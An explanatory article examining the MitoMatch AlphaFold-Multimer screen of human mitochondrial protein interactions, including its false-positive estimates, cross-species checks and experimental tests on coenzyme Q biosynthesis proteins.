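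They had already run into this problem with DONSON, a protein that helps start DNA replication. Their group ran AFM on DONSON and 70 core replication proteins and found five partners that mattered for DONSON's function. When the group screened DONSON against more than 20,000 human proteins, the functional partners were scattered among the top hundreds or even thousands of hits, because far more unrelated proteins had a chance to score well.

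Nobody knows the base rate for all human proteins. About 20,000 proteins make some 200 million possible pairs. *Proteome-wide in silico screening for human protein-protein interactions* (Schmid, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of 70,000 to 650,000 real interactions and uses 200,000 for its own calculations, or one pair in 1,000. Databases of known interactions do not establish the number either. *Predicting protein protein interactions in the human proteome* (2025) compared three of them and found only 3,988 interactions rated as confident in all three.

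Restricting the search to mitochondrial proteins raises the base rate because proteins have to be in the same place to interact. If a mitochondrial protein has ten partners, all of them mitochondrial, they make up one in 2,000 of the 20,000 human proteins but about one in 112 of the 1,123 proteins in the screen. The improvement is the ratio of the two totals, about 18, which Swaminathan and colleagues round to 20-fold.

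Limiting the screen to mitochondrial proteins is the laboratory's most effective protection against false positives, and it requires no change to AFM. It excludes partners outside the mitochondrion, so the gain is smaller for outer-membrane proteins, which can also bind proteins in the cytosol. A 20-fold gain also does not establish that the base rate in the screen was one in 100, which would require about 6,200 real interactions among the 630,003 pairs.

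### How many of the 2,895 predictions could be false

The size of the map provides a check on the assumed base rate, though the estimates here are again not from the paper. If about 3,000 of the 630,003 pairs interact, the other 627,000 would produce about 780 false positives at a rate of one per 805 pairs. That would be 27% of the 2,895 predictions.

The remaining 2,115 or so would be real. If they are 67% of all the real interactions, the total is about 3,200, close to the 3,000 assumed at the start. There would then be roughly 200 non-interacting pairs for each real one, twice the ratio the 15% figure seems to be based on, which is why this estimate is higher. The starting number makes little difference because nearly all the pairs in the screen are non-interacting either way. With 6,000 real interactions, there would still be about 775 false hits.

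Having only one false positive creates a much bigger uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for one false positive in 805 runs from about one in 32,000 to one in 145. Over 627,000 pairs, that gives from about 20 to more than 4,000 false hits. The top of that range is impossible, since the whole map has only 2,895 pairs. Recall is uncertain too, since eight successes in 12 are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 90%.

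Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the 805 pairs as independent. Each pair includes one of the same seven copper proteins, and each of those proteins appears in 115 pairs. If one of them had an unusually high or low background score, it would affect a seventh of the test.

Only 0.46% of all pairs in the screen reached the cutoff, so even if every prediction were wrong, the false positive rate could not be much higher than that. Schmid and Walter found a much higher rate in their own tests, where 19.4% of non-interacting pairs had an ipTM above 0.5. They counted only pairs for which AFM had already predicted a contact, about a quarter of the total, so the rate among all pairs was closer to 5%. At that rate, the mitochondrial screen would have returned more than 30,000 false hits.

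Several differences could explain the gap. Schmid and Walter used AFM version 2.3, ran three of the five networks, and drew proteins from the whole cell, with combined lengths of up to 3,600 amino acids. A false positive rate measured with one set of proteins and settings may not hold for another, so the rate for the copper proteins may not hold for the whole mitochondrion.

### Weighing the published figure

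The laboratory set the cutoff with the same pairs that it used to estimate the error. This usually makes a method look better than it is, because the cutoff is fitted to chance features of that sample. Here the bias in the false positive rate may be slight. If a new non-interacting pair is of the same kind as the 805, the chance that it outscores the highest of them is one in 806, whatever the distribution of scores. Placing the cutoff at the top-scoring pair and counting that pair as an error therefore gives a reasonable but very imprecise estimate, while counting no errors would have been too optimistic.

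The 805 pairs may not resemble the rest of the screen. Some of the copper proteins are very small. COX17, for instance, has 63 amino acids. Pairs of longer proteins that do not bind tend to have higher ipTMs, so a test full of short proteins could underestimate how often long ones pass the cutoff by mistake.

Neither set of pairs adequately covers closely related proteins, either. Mitochondria contain families of them, and a protein that binds one member may appear to fit the others. The laboratory reasonably removed pairs between a protein and its partner's relatives from the PDB set, because some might really interact. But these pairs remain in the screen, where they could cause errors that the PDB set cannot measure.

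Nobody has shown, also, that all 805 pairs counted as non-interacting fail to bind. Complex IV joins complexes I and III in larger assemblies called supercomplexes, so a protein that works on complex IV might occasionally touch one of the others. If the one apparent false positive is a real interaction, the test has no known errors above the cutoff, and the published FDR is too high.

Schmid and colleagues also note that some random pairs are bound to be undiscovered partners. Their error estimate depended far less on any single pair, because they used many more pairs and averaged 100 trials. Each trial mixed 250 known interactions with 249,750 random pairs, after removing any random pairs with good evidence of interaction.

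The best support for the figure of 15% comes from the PDB set, which has almost 19 times as many non-interacting pairs as the copper test. AFM found 40% of real interactions at 90% precision, with 100 non-interacting pairs for each real one, which implies a false positive rate of about one in 2,250. Over the whole screen, that rate would produce about 280 false hits, or 10% of the map. However, the estimate is based on only about seven false positives among the 15,005 pairs. The main text does not give the ipTM at which AFM reached this precision. If it was above 0.5, the false positive rate at the study's actual cutoff would be higher.

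Averaging the five models also counts in the laboratory's favour, because it removes pairs that score well by luck in one model. An FDR of 15% would mean about 430 false hits, or one for every 1,450 non-interacting pairs, which is consistent with the one in 805 seen in the copper test. That test does not contradict the published figure, but it is too small to confirm it. An FDR between 10% and 30% seems the most reasonable guess, and the rate is probably higher among pairs that no database had listed before.

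The screen's existing data could give a better estimate. The 525 matrix proteins and 112 outer-membrane proteins in MitoCarta3.0 form nearly 59,000 pairs that the inner membrane should normally keep apart. About 73 of these pairs would score above the cutoff if the false positive rate were one in 805, and about 41 if the FDR for the whole map were 15%. Some hits would need checking by hand, because matrix proteins pass through the outer membrane on their way in and may touch the import machinery there. Even so, an estimate based on dozens of errors would be much more informative than one based on a single pair.

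## The screen of 630,003 pairs and what the map contains

After choosing the cutoff, Gohil's laboratory ran AFM on all but 13 of the 1,136 proteins in MitoCarta3.0. It dropped entries it could not match to a curator-reviewed UniProt record. It also dropped proteins longer than 2,000 amino acids, which would have required too much computing, and proteins with an amino acid outside the standard 20, which AFM cannot process.

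Each of the remaining 1,123 proteins can pair with 1,122 others. Counting A with B and B with A as one pair gives 1,123 × 1,122 / 2 = 630,003 pairs, and five models of each make about 3.15 million predicted structures. The total excludes proteins paired with a second copy of themselves, so MitoMatch has no information about these pairs, although many enzymes work this way.

The limit of 2,000 amino acids applied to each protein separately, so a pair could have up to 4,000. The laboratory's PDB test set contained only pairs with a combined length below 2,000, so it did not cover the longest pairs in the screen. Those pairs are also the most likely to score too high when the proteins do not bind, because of how the ipTM formula depends on length.

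### The cost of the computation

Swaminathan and colleagues do not report how long the screen took or what hardware it ran on. Training slides from the university's computing centre give a rough idea of the computing time. In a test described in Texas A&M HPRC's *Introduction to AlphaFold* (2025), one pair of small proteins took about three hours on ordinary processors, then ten minutes on a graphics processor (GPU). According to an earlier edition, Texas A&M HPRC's *Introduction to AlphaFold* (2023), ordinary processors do about 90% of the work in DeepMind's standard workflow, mostly searching for related sequences.

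Reusing each protein's alignment saved the laboratory most of the search time. Searching again for every pair, at three hours per pair, would have taken about 1.9 million hours, while searching once per protein, at an hour and a half each, would take about 1,700 hours.

The network still had to run on every pair. At ten minutes each, that would take about 105,000 GPU hours, or six weeks on 100 GPUs. The real figure could be several times higher, because the two test proteins had only 98 and 73 amino acids, far fewer than most mitochondrial proteins. It could also be several times lower, because the test seems to have made several models with each of AFM's five networks, whereas the screen made one.

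### The scores and the network

AFM gave most pairs a very low score.

| Mean ipTM | Pairs | Share of the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 541,758 | 86.0% |
| From 0.2 to just under 0.5 | 85,350 | 13.5% |
| 0.5 or above (MitoMatch) | 2,895 | 0.46% |

The middle row, which is derived from the other two, is almost 30 times as large as the map. Some of its pairs must be real interactions, since AFM missed a third of the known copper contacts and floppy regions can lower a good model's score below 0.5. But even 1,000 real interactions would be little more than 1% of the row. Searching it for new partners would therefore be a poor use of time, though a biologist who already suspects that two proteins bind can reasonably look at a pair with a score of 0.45.

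The 2,895 predicted interactions involve 1,004 proteins, which leaves 119 with no predicted partner. Among the 1,004, the median number of partners is four and the mean is about 5.8, because some proteins have many more than others. Subunits of large complexes are the most likely to have this many, since a protein in the middle of the mitochondrial ribosome, for example, physically touches many neighbours.

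### Known and previously unreported interactions

Swaminathan and colleagues looked for each pair in six databases to see how much of the map was new. BioGRID and IntAct collect interactions from published experiments. BioPlex contains results from a large campaign that used tagged human proteins as baits, and HuRI contains results from a large yeast two-hybrid survey. The other two are the PDB and STRING, which combines many kinds of evidence that two proteins are associated.

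The six databases contained 43% of the predicted interactions, or about 1,245. The paper calls the other 57%, about 1,650, "previously unreported", meaning only that they were absent from all six. Curators do not capture every published experiment, so some of these interactions may already be in the literature.

A match is also not always evidence that two proteins touch. BioPlex baits pull down whole complexes, and STRING includes pairs linked only because they often appear in the same abstracts. The main text does not list which kinds of STRING evidence counted as a match. The 43% is therefore best read as the share of pairs that someone had already connected in some way.

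The map's errors are probably concentrated among the previously unreported interactions, which are its main attraction, because a false prediction would seldom match a database entry by chance. If 15% of the map is false, as the laboratory estimated, and nearly all the false pairs are previously unreported, about 26% of the unreported interactions are wrong. If 30% of the map is false, that figure rises to 53%.

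The laboratory also compared MitoMatch with the Complex Portal, a curated catalogue of protein complexes. MitoMatch fully recovered 56% of the catalogue's mitochondrial complexes and covered an average of 77% of the proteins in each complex. These figures favour small complexes, since a complex of two proteins needs only one correct prediction. They also seem to be based on proteins rather than the contacts between them, so AFM may have missed some contacts even in fully recovered complexes.

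The recovered complexes include the mitochondrial ribosome and the respiratory chain complexes, all of which have experimental structures. Structures of the human ribosome and several respiratory complexes were public before AFM's training cutoff, so AFM may have learned those arrangements directly from the PDB. Recovering them is a useful check that the screen worked, but it does not show how well AFM does on an unfamiliar pair.

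### Models of contacts that had no structure

The map also includes three-dimensional models of known interactions for which, according to Swaminathan and colleagues, no structure existed. One is the mitochondrial processing peptidase, a complex of PMPCA and PMPCB that cuts the targeting signal off many proteins after they enter the matrix. Another is a three-protein complex that helps load the amino acid glutamine onto its transfer RNA. AFM's prediction of the peptidase may have benefited from the structure of the yeast version, which crystallographers had solved years before the training cutoff.

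The model of COX2 with COX20 is more informative. COX2 is one of the three core proteins of cytochrome *c* oxidase, all of which are made inside the mitochondrion. *COX16 promotes COX2 metallation and assembly during respiratory complex IV biogenesis* explains that this enzyme requires many assembly factors, and COX20 is one that acts on COX2. These factors leave before the enzyme is complete, so a structure of the finished enzyme cannot show where they were attached. Pairwise prediction suits such contacts because it does not require isolating a short-lived intermediate.

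BOLA3 and GLRX5 both help make iron–sulphur clusters, the small metal-containing groups that many respiratory proteins need. AFM's model leaves out the cluster. If the cluster helps hold the proteins together, the model is missing part of the interface, and a biologist would have to infer the metal's position from the positions of the amino acids that could bind it.

### Partners for the uncharacterized proteins

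MitoMatch lists at least one partner for 85 of the 101 uncharacterized proteins (84%), compared with about 90% of the other proteins in the screen. The proposed partners belong to many different pathways, so the screen did not link them all to the same few large complexes.

A protein could easily have one partner by chance, though. If 15% of the map's pairs are false, that is about 430 pairs. Spread randomly over 1,123 proteins, they would give each protein an average of 0.77 false partners, and about 54% would have at least one. At that rate, around 54 of the 101 could have a partner by chance alone. This rough calculation, which is not from the paper, probably overstates the problem, because false hits tend to collect on particular proteins. Still, one partner just above the cutoff is much weaker evidence than several high-scoring partners in the same pathway.

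Swaminathan and colleagues point to two uncharacterized proteins whose predicted partners other groups had already identified in the laboratory.

#### TCAIM and OGDH

AFM predicted that TCAIM binds OGDH, an enzyme in the complex that converts α-ketoglutarate into succinyl-CoA. *Biallelic variants in OGDH encoding oxoglutarate dehydrogenase lead to a neurodevelopmental disorder* describes this reaction, a step in the cycle that breaks down fuel in the matrix. The abstract of the laboratory study, *Targeted degradation of the α-ketoglutarate dehydrogenase mediated by a mitochondrial DNAJC protein* (OmicsDI), identifies TCAIM as a co-chaperone, a protein that assists chaperones. Co-chaperones usually act on unfolded proteins without much preference, but TCAIM binds OGDH specifically and suppresses its function in cultured cells and in mice.

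The same researchers determined the structure of the two proteins together. RCSB PDB's *Cryo-electron microscopic structure of the 2-oxoglutarate dehydrogenase(E1) with TCAIM complex* lists a resolution of 2.86 Å and a release date of 1 May 2024, six years after AFM's training data ends, so AFM could not have learned this contact from the structure. The experiment also shows that TCAIM touches OGDH directly.

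The structure has two copies of OGDH and one of TCAIM, whereas the screen modelled one of each. The pair still passed the cutoff, so leaving out the second OGDH did not stop the screen from detecting this interaction. The main text reports that the prediction and the structure agree on the partner, but it gives no measure of how closely AFM's predicted interface matches the real one.

AFM also paired TCAIM with HSPA9, the main mitochondrial chaperone of the Hsp70 family. Co-chaperones of TCAIM's type normally work with an Hsp70, so this pairing is plausible. It would be equally plausible for TCAIM's relatives, whereas the pairing with OGDH distinguishes TCAIM from them.

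#### C16ORF91 and cytochrome *b*

AFM predicted two partners for C16ORF91, a small inner-membrane protein. One is cytochrome *b* (MT-CYB), the core subunit of respiratory complex III that the mitochondrion itself makes. The other is UQCC1, which helps the mitochondrion make cytochrome *b*.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported the experiments in *Mitochondrial microproteins link metabolic cues to respiratory chain biogenesis*. They tagged another small protein, BRAWNIN, in mouse hearts and pulled it out of the mitochondria, and C16ORF91, UQCC1 and UQCC2 came with it. Pulling on C16ORF91 instead brought down the same group, and on a gel these proteins moved together in a complex of about 240 kilodaltons.

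The researchers then deleted C16ORF91 in mouse muscle cells. UQCC1 levels stayed normal, but the protein detached from its complexes and the membrane, and the cells had much less fully assembled complex III. Liang and colleagues concluded that C16ORF91 anchors UQCC1 and UQCC2 to the inner membrane while the mitochondrion makes cytochrome *b*, and they renamed it UQCC4.

This is good evidence for the pathway and for an association with UQCC1, but weaker evidence that C16ORF91 touches cytochrome *b*. *Mutations in the UQCC1-Interacting Protein, UQCC2, Cause Human Complex III Deficiency* reports that, among radioactively labelled proteins the mitochondrion had just made, only cytochrome *b* was recovered with UQCC1. C16ORF91 may therefore be connected to cytochrome *b* only indirectly, through UQCC1, and AFM's model of direct contact remains a prediction. Swaminathan and colleagues describe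 both this case and TCAIM as cross-validation, but a structure shows the contact only for TCAIM.

Two successes are also weak evidence about the other 83 proteins. The paper presents selected cases where recent experiments agreed with the map, and its main text does not give the number of uncharacterized proteins for which recent experiments found a partner that AFM missed. A fairer test would take every partner that biologists have published since 2020 for the 101 proteins and count how many are in MitoMatch.

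### The same pairs in 11 other species

If two proteins work together in humans, their counterparts often work together in other species too. The laboratory looked for counterparts of its 2,895 pairs in chimpanzee, mouse, rat, frog, zebrafish, fruit fly, nematode worm, slime mould, thale cress (a small flowering plant), fission yeast and baker's yeast. It then ran AFM on the pairs it found.

It identified counterparts with a method called reciprocal best hits. The method finds a human protein's closest match among all the proteins of baker's yeast, then finds that yeast protein's closest match among all human proteins. The two proteins count as counterparts only if the second search returns the original human protein. The second search guards against confusing members of a protein family, but it can miss a true counterpart when one species has several nearly identical copies of a gene.

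A pair can be tested in another species only if both proteins have counterparts there, which becomes rarer with evolutionary distance. Baker's yeast, for instance, has no respiratory complex I, so pairs that include a complex I subunit can't be tested in yeast. The main text gives results for three species, and the numbers of hits in the table are calculated from its percentages.

| Species | Pairs with both counterparts | Predicted to interact | Approximate number of hits |
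|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 2,787 | 93% | 2,590 |
| Mouse | 2,768 | 87% | 2,410 |
| Baker's yeast | 383 | 44% | 170 |

About 6% of the human map thus has a matching prediction in yeast.

For this analysis, the laboratory relaxed its rule and accepted a pair if any of the five models had an ipTM above 0.5. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that pairs selected from the human map are already much more likely to be real than random ones, which is a fair reason for a lower threshold. But using the best of five scores instead of the mean admits more false pairs, so the percentages are higher than the original rule would have produced.

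#### How independent the other species are

A matching prediction in yeast is weaker evidence for a human pair if AFM tends to make the same mistakes in both species. Suppose that 15% of the 383 pairs with yeast counterparts, about 57, were false in humans. If AFM's errors in the two species were unrelated, and it passed about one false pair in 800, almost none of the 57 would pass again, so nearly all of the 170 yeast hits would be real. If the errors were the same in both species, false pairs would pass again as often as real ones, and a yeast hit would not make a pair more likely to be real.

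Chimpanzee is close to the second case. Many of its proteins are identical to the human ones or differ at only a few positions, and a database search with either version finds almost the same relatives. AFM therefore gets nearly the same input both times, and the 93% measures how repeatable its predictions are. Even under the easier rule, 7% of pairs failed. Some probably scored only just above 0.5 in humans, and others may have failed because the chimpanzee databases contain incomplete sequences. Mouse proteins differ more, but most of the same objection applies.

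Yeast is a better test, but it is only partly independent because the alignment for a human protein can include its yeast counterpart, and vice versa. If a misleading pattern in those shared sequences caused a false hit in humans, it could also cause one in yeast. However, AFM models a different protein in yeast, and the different sequence changes which relatives rank as most similar and therefore how AFM pairs sequences within each species. A false hit that depended on a quirk of the human protein or on one bad pairing would often disappear.

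A failure in yeast is weak evidence against a human interaction. The interaction may have evolved after the human and yeast lineages separated, or the search may have picked the wrong yeast protein as the counterpart. The 383 pairs are also unrepresentative, because they involve old proteins that have changed slowly enough for the search to recognize them. Many belong to the well-studied core of the mitochondrion, and the result can't be extended to uncharacterized proteins found only in animals.

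The percentages would be easier to interpret with a control, such as running the counterparts of human pairs that scored just below 0.5, or of pairs believed not to interact, under the same relaxed rule. The main text includes no such comparison. Laboratory data would provide a more independent check because their errors would have different causes. One source is the experimental map of yeast mitochondria in Jessulat, Phanse and colleagues (2026), *Global mitochondrial connectivity map reveals the landscape of yeast functional assemblies*.

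#### Which interactions are conserved

The laboratory also sorted the scores by MitoCarta3.0's 149 pathways. Interactions within a pathway kept higher scores across species than those between pathways. The exceptions mostly linked respiratory-chain subunits with the factors that assemble them, or involved proteins that make or carry copper, haem and iron–sulphur clusters.

Swaminathan and colleagues connect this with an earlier experiment by other researchers, who replaced yeast genes with human ones. Genes for energy metabolism and cofactors were among those that could be swapped. A human protein that works in yeast probably still interacts with at least some of its yeast partners, so the experiment supports conservation in these pathways without relying on AFM, although it does not test any particular pair.

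#### The species score and the conservation score

For each human pair, the supplementary data include two scores to help biologists choose what to test. The species score is the sum of the pair's ipTM values in all species that have counterparts of both proteins. The conservation score is the fraction of those species in which AFM predicted an interaction. The table shows both scores for three invented pairs, leaving out the human score.

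| Invented pair | Results in other species | Species score | Conservation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient pair | 0.6 in six species, 0.3 in five | 5.1 | 55% |
| Vertebrate pair | 0.8 in all five vertebrates | 4.0 | 100% |
| Recent pair | 0.7 in chimpanzee only | 0.7 | 100% |

The recent pair's perfect conservation score is based on a near-copy of the human prediction. The ancient pair has the highest species score mainly because its proteins exist in more species. Neither score adjusts for how closely the species are related, so chimpanzee, mouse and rat count as three results even though they provide nearly the same evidence. A biologist would do better to look at the individual scores and give most weight to hits in distantly related species.

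### Using a MitoMatch entry

The MitoMatch website provides the predicted structures and AFM's confidence data for download. The laboratory has also deposited its computational data in Zenodo, a public research archive. The files include the predicted aligned error for each pair of residues and the pLDDT, AFM's confidence in the position of each residue relative to its immediate surroundings. Users can examine the interface directly with these files instead of relying on the mean ipTM.

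Someone who looked up C16ORF91 without knowing the earlier experiments could start by comparing its predicted partners. UQCC1 and cytochrome *b* take part in the same process, so both predictions are more believable than they would be if the partners belonged to unrelated pathways. They could then check whether the predicted aligned error between the two proteins in each pair is low, and whether the contact is in the same place in all five models. They could also calculate Dunbrack's ipSAE from the same data to reduce the influence of floppy regions.

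The membrane provides another check. Liang and colleagues found that the tail end of C16ORF91 sits in the intermembrane space, and the protein probably crosses the inner membrane once. UQCC1 works in the matrix, on the other side of that membrane, where the mitochondrion makes cytochrome *b*. A model that has UQCC1 touching the tail of C16ORF91 rather than its front end would therefore be wrong, even with a high score.

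Many mitochondrial proteins are made with a targeting signal at the front that directs them into the mitochondrion, where the processing peptidase cuts it off. The published methods list no step for removing these signals before the screen. If AFM places a contact on one of them, the finished protein could not make that contact. A signal outside the interface may still lower the ipTM by adding a floppy region.

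A user can also overlay the models for one protein to see whether its partners compete. If two partners occupy the same surface, they cannot both bind the same copy of the protein at once. They may bind at different times, or one prediction may be wrong. The user has to look elsewhere for predictions of a protein binding a copy of itself. The AlphaFold Database has begun to include such complexes, as Han, Tsenkov, Venanzi and colleagues describe in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*.

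A predicted contact does not show what the interaction does. Experiments showed that TCAIM reduces the amount of OGDH, but a biologist with only the model of the two proteins might well have guessed that TCAIM helps the enzyme fold, since co-chaperones usually help proteins fold. Biologists could have used the map to choose these two proteins for study, but they would still have had to change the level of TCAIM in an experiment to learn the direction of the effect.

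The model predicts which residues touch, which makes it much easier to design an experiment that changes a few of them and tests whether the proteins still bind. Schmid and colleagues note that such mutations, together with tests of function, have confirmed several top-ranked AFM predictions, including partners of proteins involved in DNA replication, DNA repair and fertilization. If the altered protein still folds and reaches the mitochondrion but no longer binds, the result supports both the partnership and the predicted place of contact. If it misfolds or doesn't reach the mitochondrion, that would be a simpler explanation for the loss of binding.

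## Testing predictions: the proteins that make coenzyme Q

Swaminathan and colleagues tested two groups of predictions in the laboratory. One group involved the proteins that make coenzyme Q, a fatty molecule that the respiratory chain needs. Biologists already knew most of these proteins and had good evidence that many work in a cluster, but they had a structure for only one of the contacts between proteins in the cluster.

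### What coenzyme Q does and how cells build it

Coenzyme Q (CoQ) carries electrons through the inner membrane from respiratory complexes I and II to complex III. It also accepts electrons from enzymes that break down fats and detoxify sulphide, and it protects lipids from oxidation in other membranes of the cell. Guerra and Pagliarini, who also co-wrote the MitoMatch paper, describe these other roles in *Coenzyme Q biochemistry and biosynthesis* (2023). The molecule's ring-shaped head takes up and releases electrons, and its long oily tail keeps it in the membrane. In humans the tail has ten repeating units, which is why the dietary supplement is called CoQ10.

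Cells build CoQ in four stages. They make a simple ring, which mammals derive from the amino acid tyrosine, and a tail, which Coq1 assembles from small units. Coq2 then attaches the tail to the ring. Finally, several other Coq proteins modify the ring into its functional form. Biologists write the yeast names as Coq and the human ones as COQ, and the numbers mostly match. Humans have two versions of Coq8, called COQ8A and COQ8B.

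When Guerra and Pagliarini wrote their review, two of the ring modifications had no known enzyme. In *In vitro construction of the COQ metabolon unveils the molecular determinants*, Nicoll, Alvigini and colleagues (2024) found the enzymes by rebuilding the whole ring-modification stage in a test tube. COQ proteins are unstable outside the cell, so the researchers inferred the sequences that the ancestor of all four-limbed animals probably had about 350 million years ago, and made those proteins in bacteria. The reconstructed proteins are more than 75% identical to the human ones and easier to handle. The researchers also gave the starting ring a tail of only one unit so that it would dissolve.

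| Step | Change to the ring | Protein |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add a hydroxyl group at position 5 | COQ6 |
| 2 | Add a methyl group to that hydroxyl | COQ3 |
| 3 | Remove the carboxyl group at position 1 | COQ4 |
| 4 | Add a hydroxyl group at position 1 | COQ6 |
| 5 | Add a methyl group at position 2 | COQ5 |
| 6 | Add a hydroxyl group at position 6 | COQ7, with help from COQ9 |
| 7 | Add a methyl group to that hydroxyl | COQ3 |

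Nicoll and colleagues mixed all the proteins with the starting ring and got finished, short-tailed CoQ. When they left out one enzyme, the molecule it normally acts on built up, which supports the order in the table. Each enzyme also worked without the others.

### The cluster of enzymes

A metabolon is a cluster of enzymes that carry out successive steps of a pathway and pass the product of one step to the next. Enzymes can join and leave the cluster, unlike the subunits of cytochrome *c* oxidase. CoQ synthesis is a good candidate for this arrangement because its intermediates are extremely oily and some of the early ones are toxic to yeast. A cluster could take an intermediate from the membrane, make all the changes to it and keep it from escaping half-finished.

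The CoQ metabolon, also called complex Q, sits on the matrix side of the inner membrane. In living yeast, the ring-modifying proteins need CoQ intermediates to gather, and they do so at several distinct spots, according to *Coenzyme Q biosynthetic proteins assemble* (2019). Nobody has purified the natural complex well enough to solve its structure. Guerra and Pagliarini could not say whether it is one uniform complex or a changing collection of smaller ones.

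### Which proteins came down together

To find the members of complex Q, Swaminathan and colleagues made yeast strains that each had a tag on one of nine proteins (Coq1 to Coq6, Coq8, Coq9 and Coq11). They did not tag Coq7 or Coq10. They treated isolated mitochondria with a chemical cross-linker for an hour, then used co-IP and mass spectrometry to identify the proteins pulled down with each tagged protein. They ran each experiment three times and compared the results with those from untagged mitochondria, since some proteins stick to the beads even when there is no tag.

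Six of the nine tagged proteins (Coq3, Coq4, Coq5, Coq6, Coq9 and Coq11) each consistently brought down the same core group: Coq3 to Coq7, Coq9 and Coq11. Coq1 and Coq2 brought down no other Coq proteins, which fits their earlier roles in making and attaching the tail. Coq8 brought down only Coq3 and itself.

Some of the experiments also recovered Yah1, a protein that supplies electrons. This is reassuring because Nicoll and colleagues found that COQ6 did nothing until they added the animal counterpart of Yah1 and the enzyme that gives it electrons. Yah1 and Coq6 must therefore come close together at some point.

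The boundary of the group is less certain than its core. Guerra and Pagliarini's review counts Coq8 as a core member, and *An AlphaFold Structure Analysis of COQ2 as Key a Component* (2024) also places the human version of Coq2 in the complex. A failed co-IP is weak evidence against either, since the tag or the detergent may have disrupted the binding. Leaving out the tail-making proteins does have some independent support. *Fmp30p is a mitochondrial phosphatidylinositol hydrolase that modulates CoQ biosynthesis* reports that in yeast lacking the protein Fmp30, levels of nearly all complex Q members rise slightly, while those of the other Coq proteins do not.

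None of this shows which proteins touch. The co-IP results are compatible with contact in all 21 possible pairs of the seven core proteins. They are equally compatible with a chain in which each protein touches only its neighbours, because the cross-linker would hold the chain together and any tagged protein would pull out the rest. Identifying the amino acids that the linker had joined would have narrowed the possibilities, but the published methods describe only identifying the proteins and measuring their amounts.

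### The nine predicted contacts

Swaminathan and colleagues then ran AFM on the yeast proteins Coq1 to Coq11. They included all eleven because the co-IP conditions might have hidden some interactions. AFM returned nine high-confidence pairs, eight of which appear in the main text. MitoMatch also includes many of the nine as pairs of the human counterparts. As with the other yeast comparisons, though, the two sets of predictions are not fully independent.

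AFM accepted nine of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven proteins, or about 16%, compared with 0.46% in the full mitochondrial screen. Proteins from one pathway are far more likely to bind each other than proteins picked at random, and testing so few pairs should produce few false positives. The expected number is less than 0.1 at the copper test's rate of one in 805, and two or three at the rate of roughly 5% implied by Schmid and Walter's data. These estimates are not from the paper, but they suggest that most of the nine are probably real.

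The table compares the eight named pairs with the co-IP results.

| Predicted pair | Co-IP result |
|---|---|
| Coq7 and Coq9 | Coq9 brought down Coq7 (Coq7 not tagged) |
| Coq3 and Coq6 | Each brought down the other |
| Coq3 and Coq5 | Each brought down the other |
| Coq5 and Coq9 | Each brought down the other |
| Coq4 and Coq7 | Coq4 brought down Coq7 (Coq7 not tagged) |
| Coq6 and Coq8 | Coq8 did not bring down Coq6, and Coq6 did not consistently bring down Coq8 |
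| Coq7 and Coq8 | Coq8 did not bring down Coq7 (Coq7 not tagged) |
| Coq6 and Coq10 | Coq6 did not consistently bring down Coq10 (Coq10 not tagged) |

Swaminathan and colleagues describe the predictions as consistent with the co-IP data. The first five pairs do match, but so would any other pair within the core group. Eight pairs picked at random from the 55 would include about three in the core on average, and five or more about one time in eight. The co-IP data support the view that these proteins work in the same cluster, but they offer very little evidence that AFM chose the right pairs within it.

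The paper also argues that contact between Coq3 and Coq6 makes biochemical sense because the two act one after the other. The same argument would favour many other pairs, since six of the ten possible pairs among the five ring-modifying enzymes carry out consecutive steps in the order that Nicoll and colleagues worked out. AFM's other two named pairs of enzymes, Coq3 with Coq5 and Coq4 with Coq7, do not carry out consecutive steps. *Complete Enzyme Clustering Enhances Coenzyme Q Biosynthesis via Substrate Channeling* (Wang, Gottinger and colleagues, 2025) provides better support for Coq3 and Coq6 because it reported the same interaction, as Swaminathan and colleagues note.

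Coq11 is harder to explain because it co-purified with the core group, including when Coq11 itself was tagged, yet none of the nine predicted pairs includes it. It must be attached to something. AFM may have missed the contact, as it missed four of the 12 known ones in the copper pathway, or Coq11 may bind a surface that forms only when several other proteins come together.

### The structure of COQ7 with COQ9

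The strongest check on any of these predictions is a 2.4 Å experimental structure of the human proteins COQ7 and COQ9, which Aydin and Frost (2022) deposited in the PDB as *Structure of the NADH-bound human COQ7:COQ9 complex*. The PDB released it in November 2022, more than four years after AFM's training data ends, so AFM could not have copied the arrangement. According to Swaminathan and colleagues, AFM accurately predicted both the shape of each protein and the surface where they meet. Their main text overlays the predicted and experimental structures but doesn't measure how much they differ.

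Biologists already knew that COQ9 helps COQ7, because cells with a damaged COQ9 accumulate the molecule that COQ7 normally modifies. AFM's success in identifying the pair is therefore less impressive than its success in identifying where they bind. The real assembly is also much larger than AFM's model. *Structure and functionality of a multimeric human COQ7:COQ9 complex* (2022) describes two COQ7–COQ9 pairs that join into a curved group of four and bend the membrane, perhaps opening a path for CoQ intermediates to reach the proteins. Two of these groups form an assembly of eight with lipids trapped inside. AFM received one copy of each protein and no lipids, so its model shows only a single contact and not the bent membrane.

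AFM predicted an arrangement of yeast Coq7 and Coq9 very similar to the human structure. The human structure makes that prediction believable, though nobody has solved the yeast version. It is weaker evidence for the other predicted pairs, because Coq7 and Coq9 had the highest score of the nine and their human counterparts bind firmly enough to survive purification and imaging. AFM could be right about this pair and still do badly on proteins that bind more weakly or briefly.

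### Why Coq8 brought down so little

AFM predicts that Coq8 binds Coq6 and Coq7, but tagged Coq8 recovered neither. Swaminathan and colleagues suggest that Coq8 binds the cluster only briefly, and results from other laboratories support this. When Nicoll and colleagues mixed COQ3, COQ4, COQ5, COQ6, COQ7 and COQ9 and separated the mixture by size, the six proteins travelled together as one peak, but COQ8B did not travel efficiently with them. Yet adding COQ8B and ATP to the full reaction raised CoQ output about five-fold, so that roughly a quarter of the starting material became CoQ.

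Gottinger, Malatesta and colleagues (2026), in *COQ8 chaperones coenzyme Q lipid intermediates through ATP-driven structural gating*, propose a mechanism that would explain both results. In their account, COQ8 binds a CoQ intermediate in a pocket, delivers it to the other enzymes and uses ATP to control access to the pocket. They describe COQ8's contacts with the cluster as "loose". Their crystal structure shows the pocket, which helps explain how COQ8 handles the intermediate, but does not establish which COQ protein COQ8 touches.

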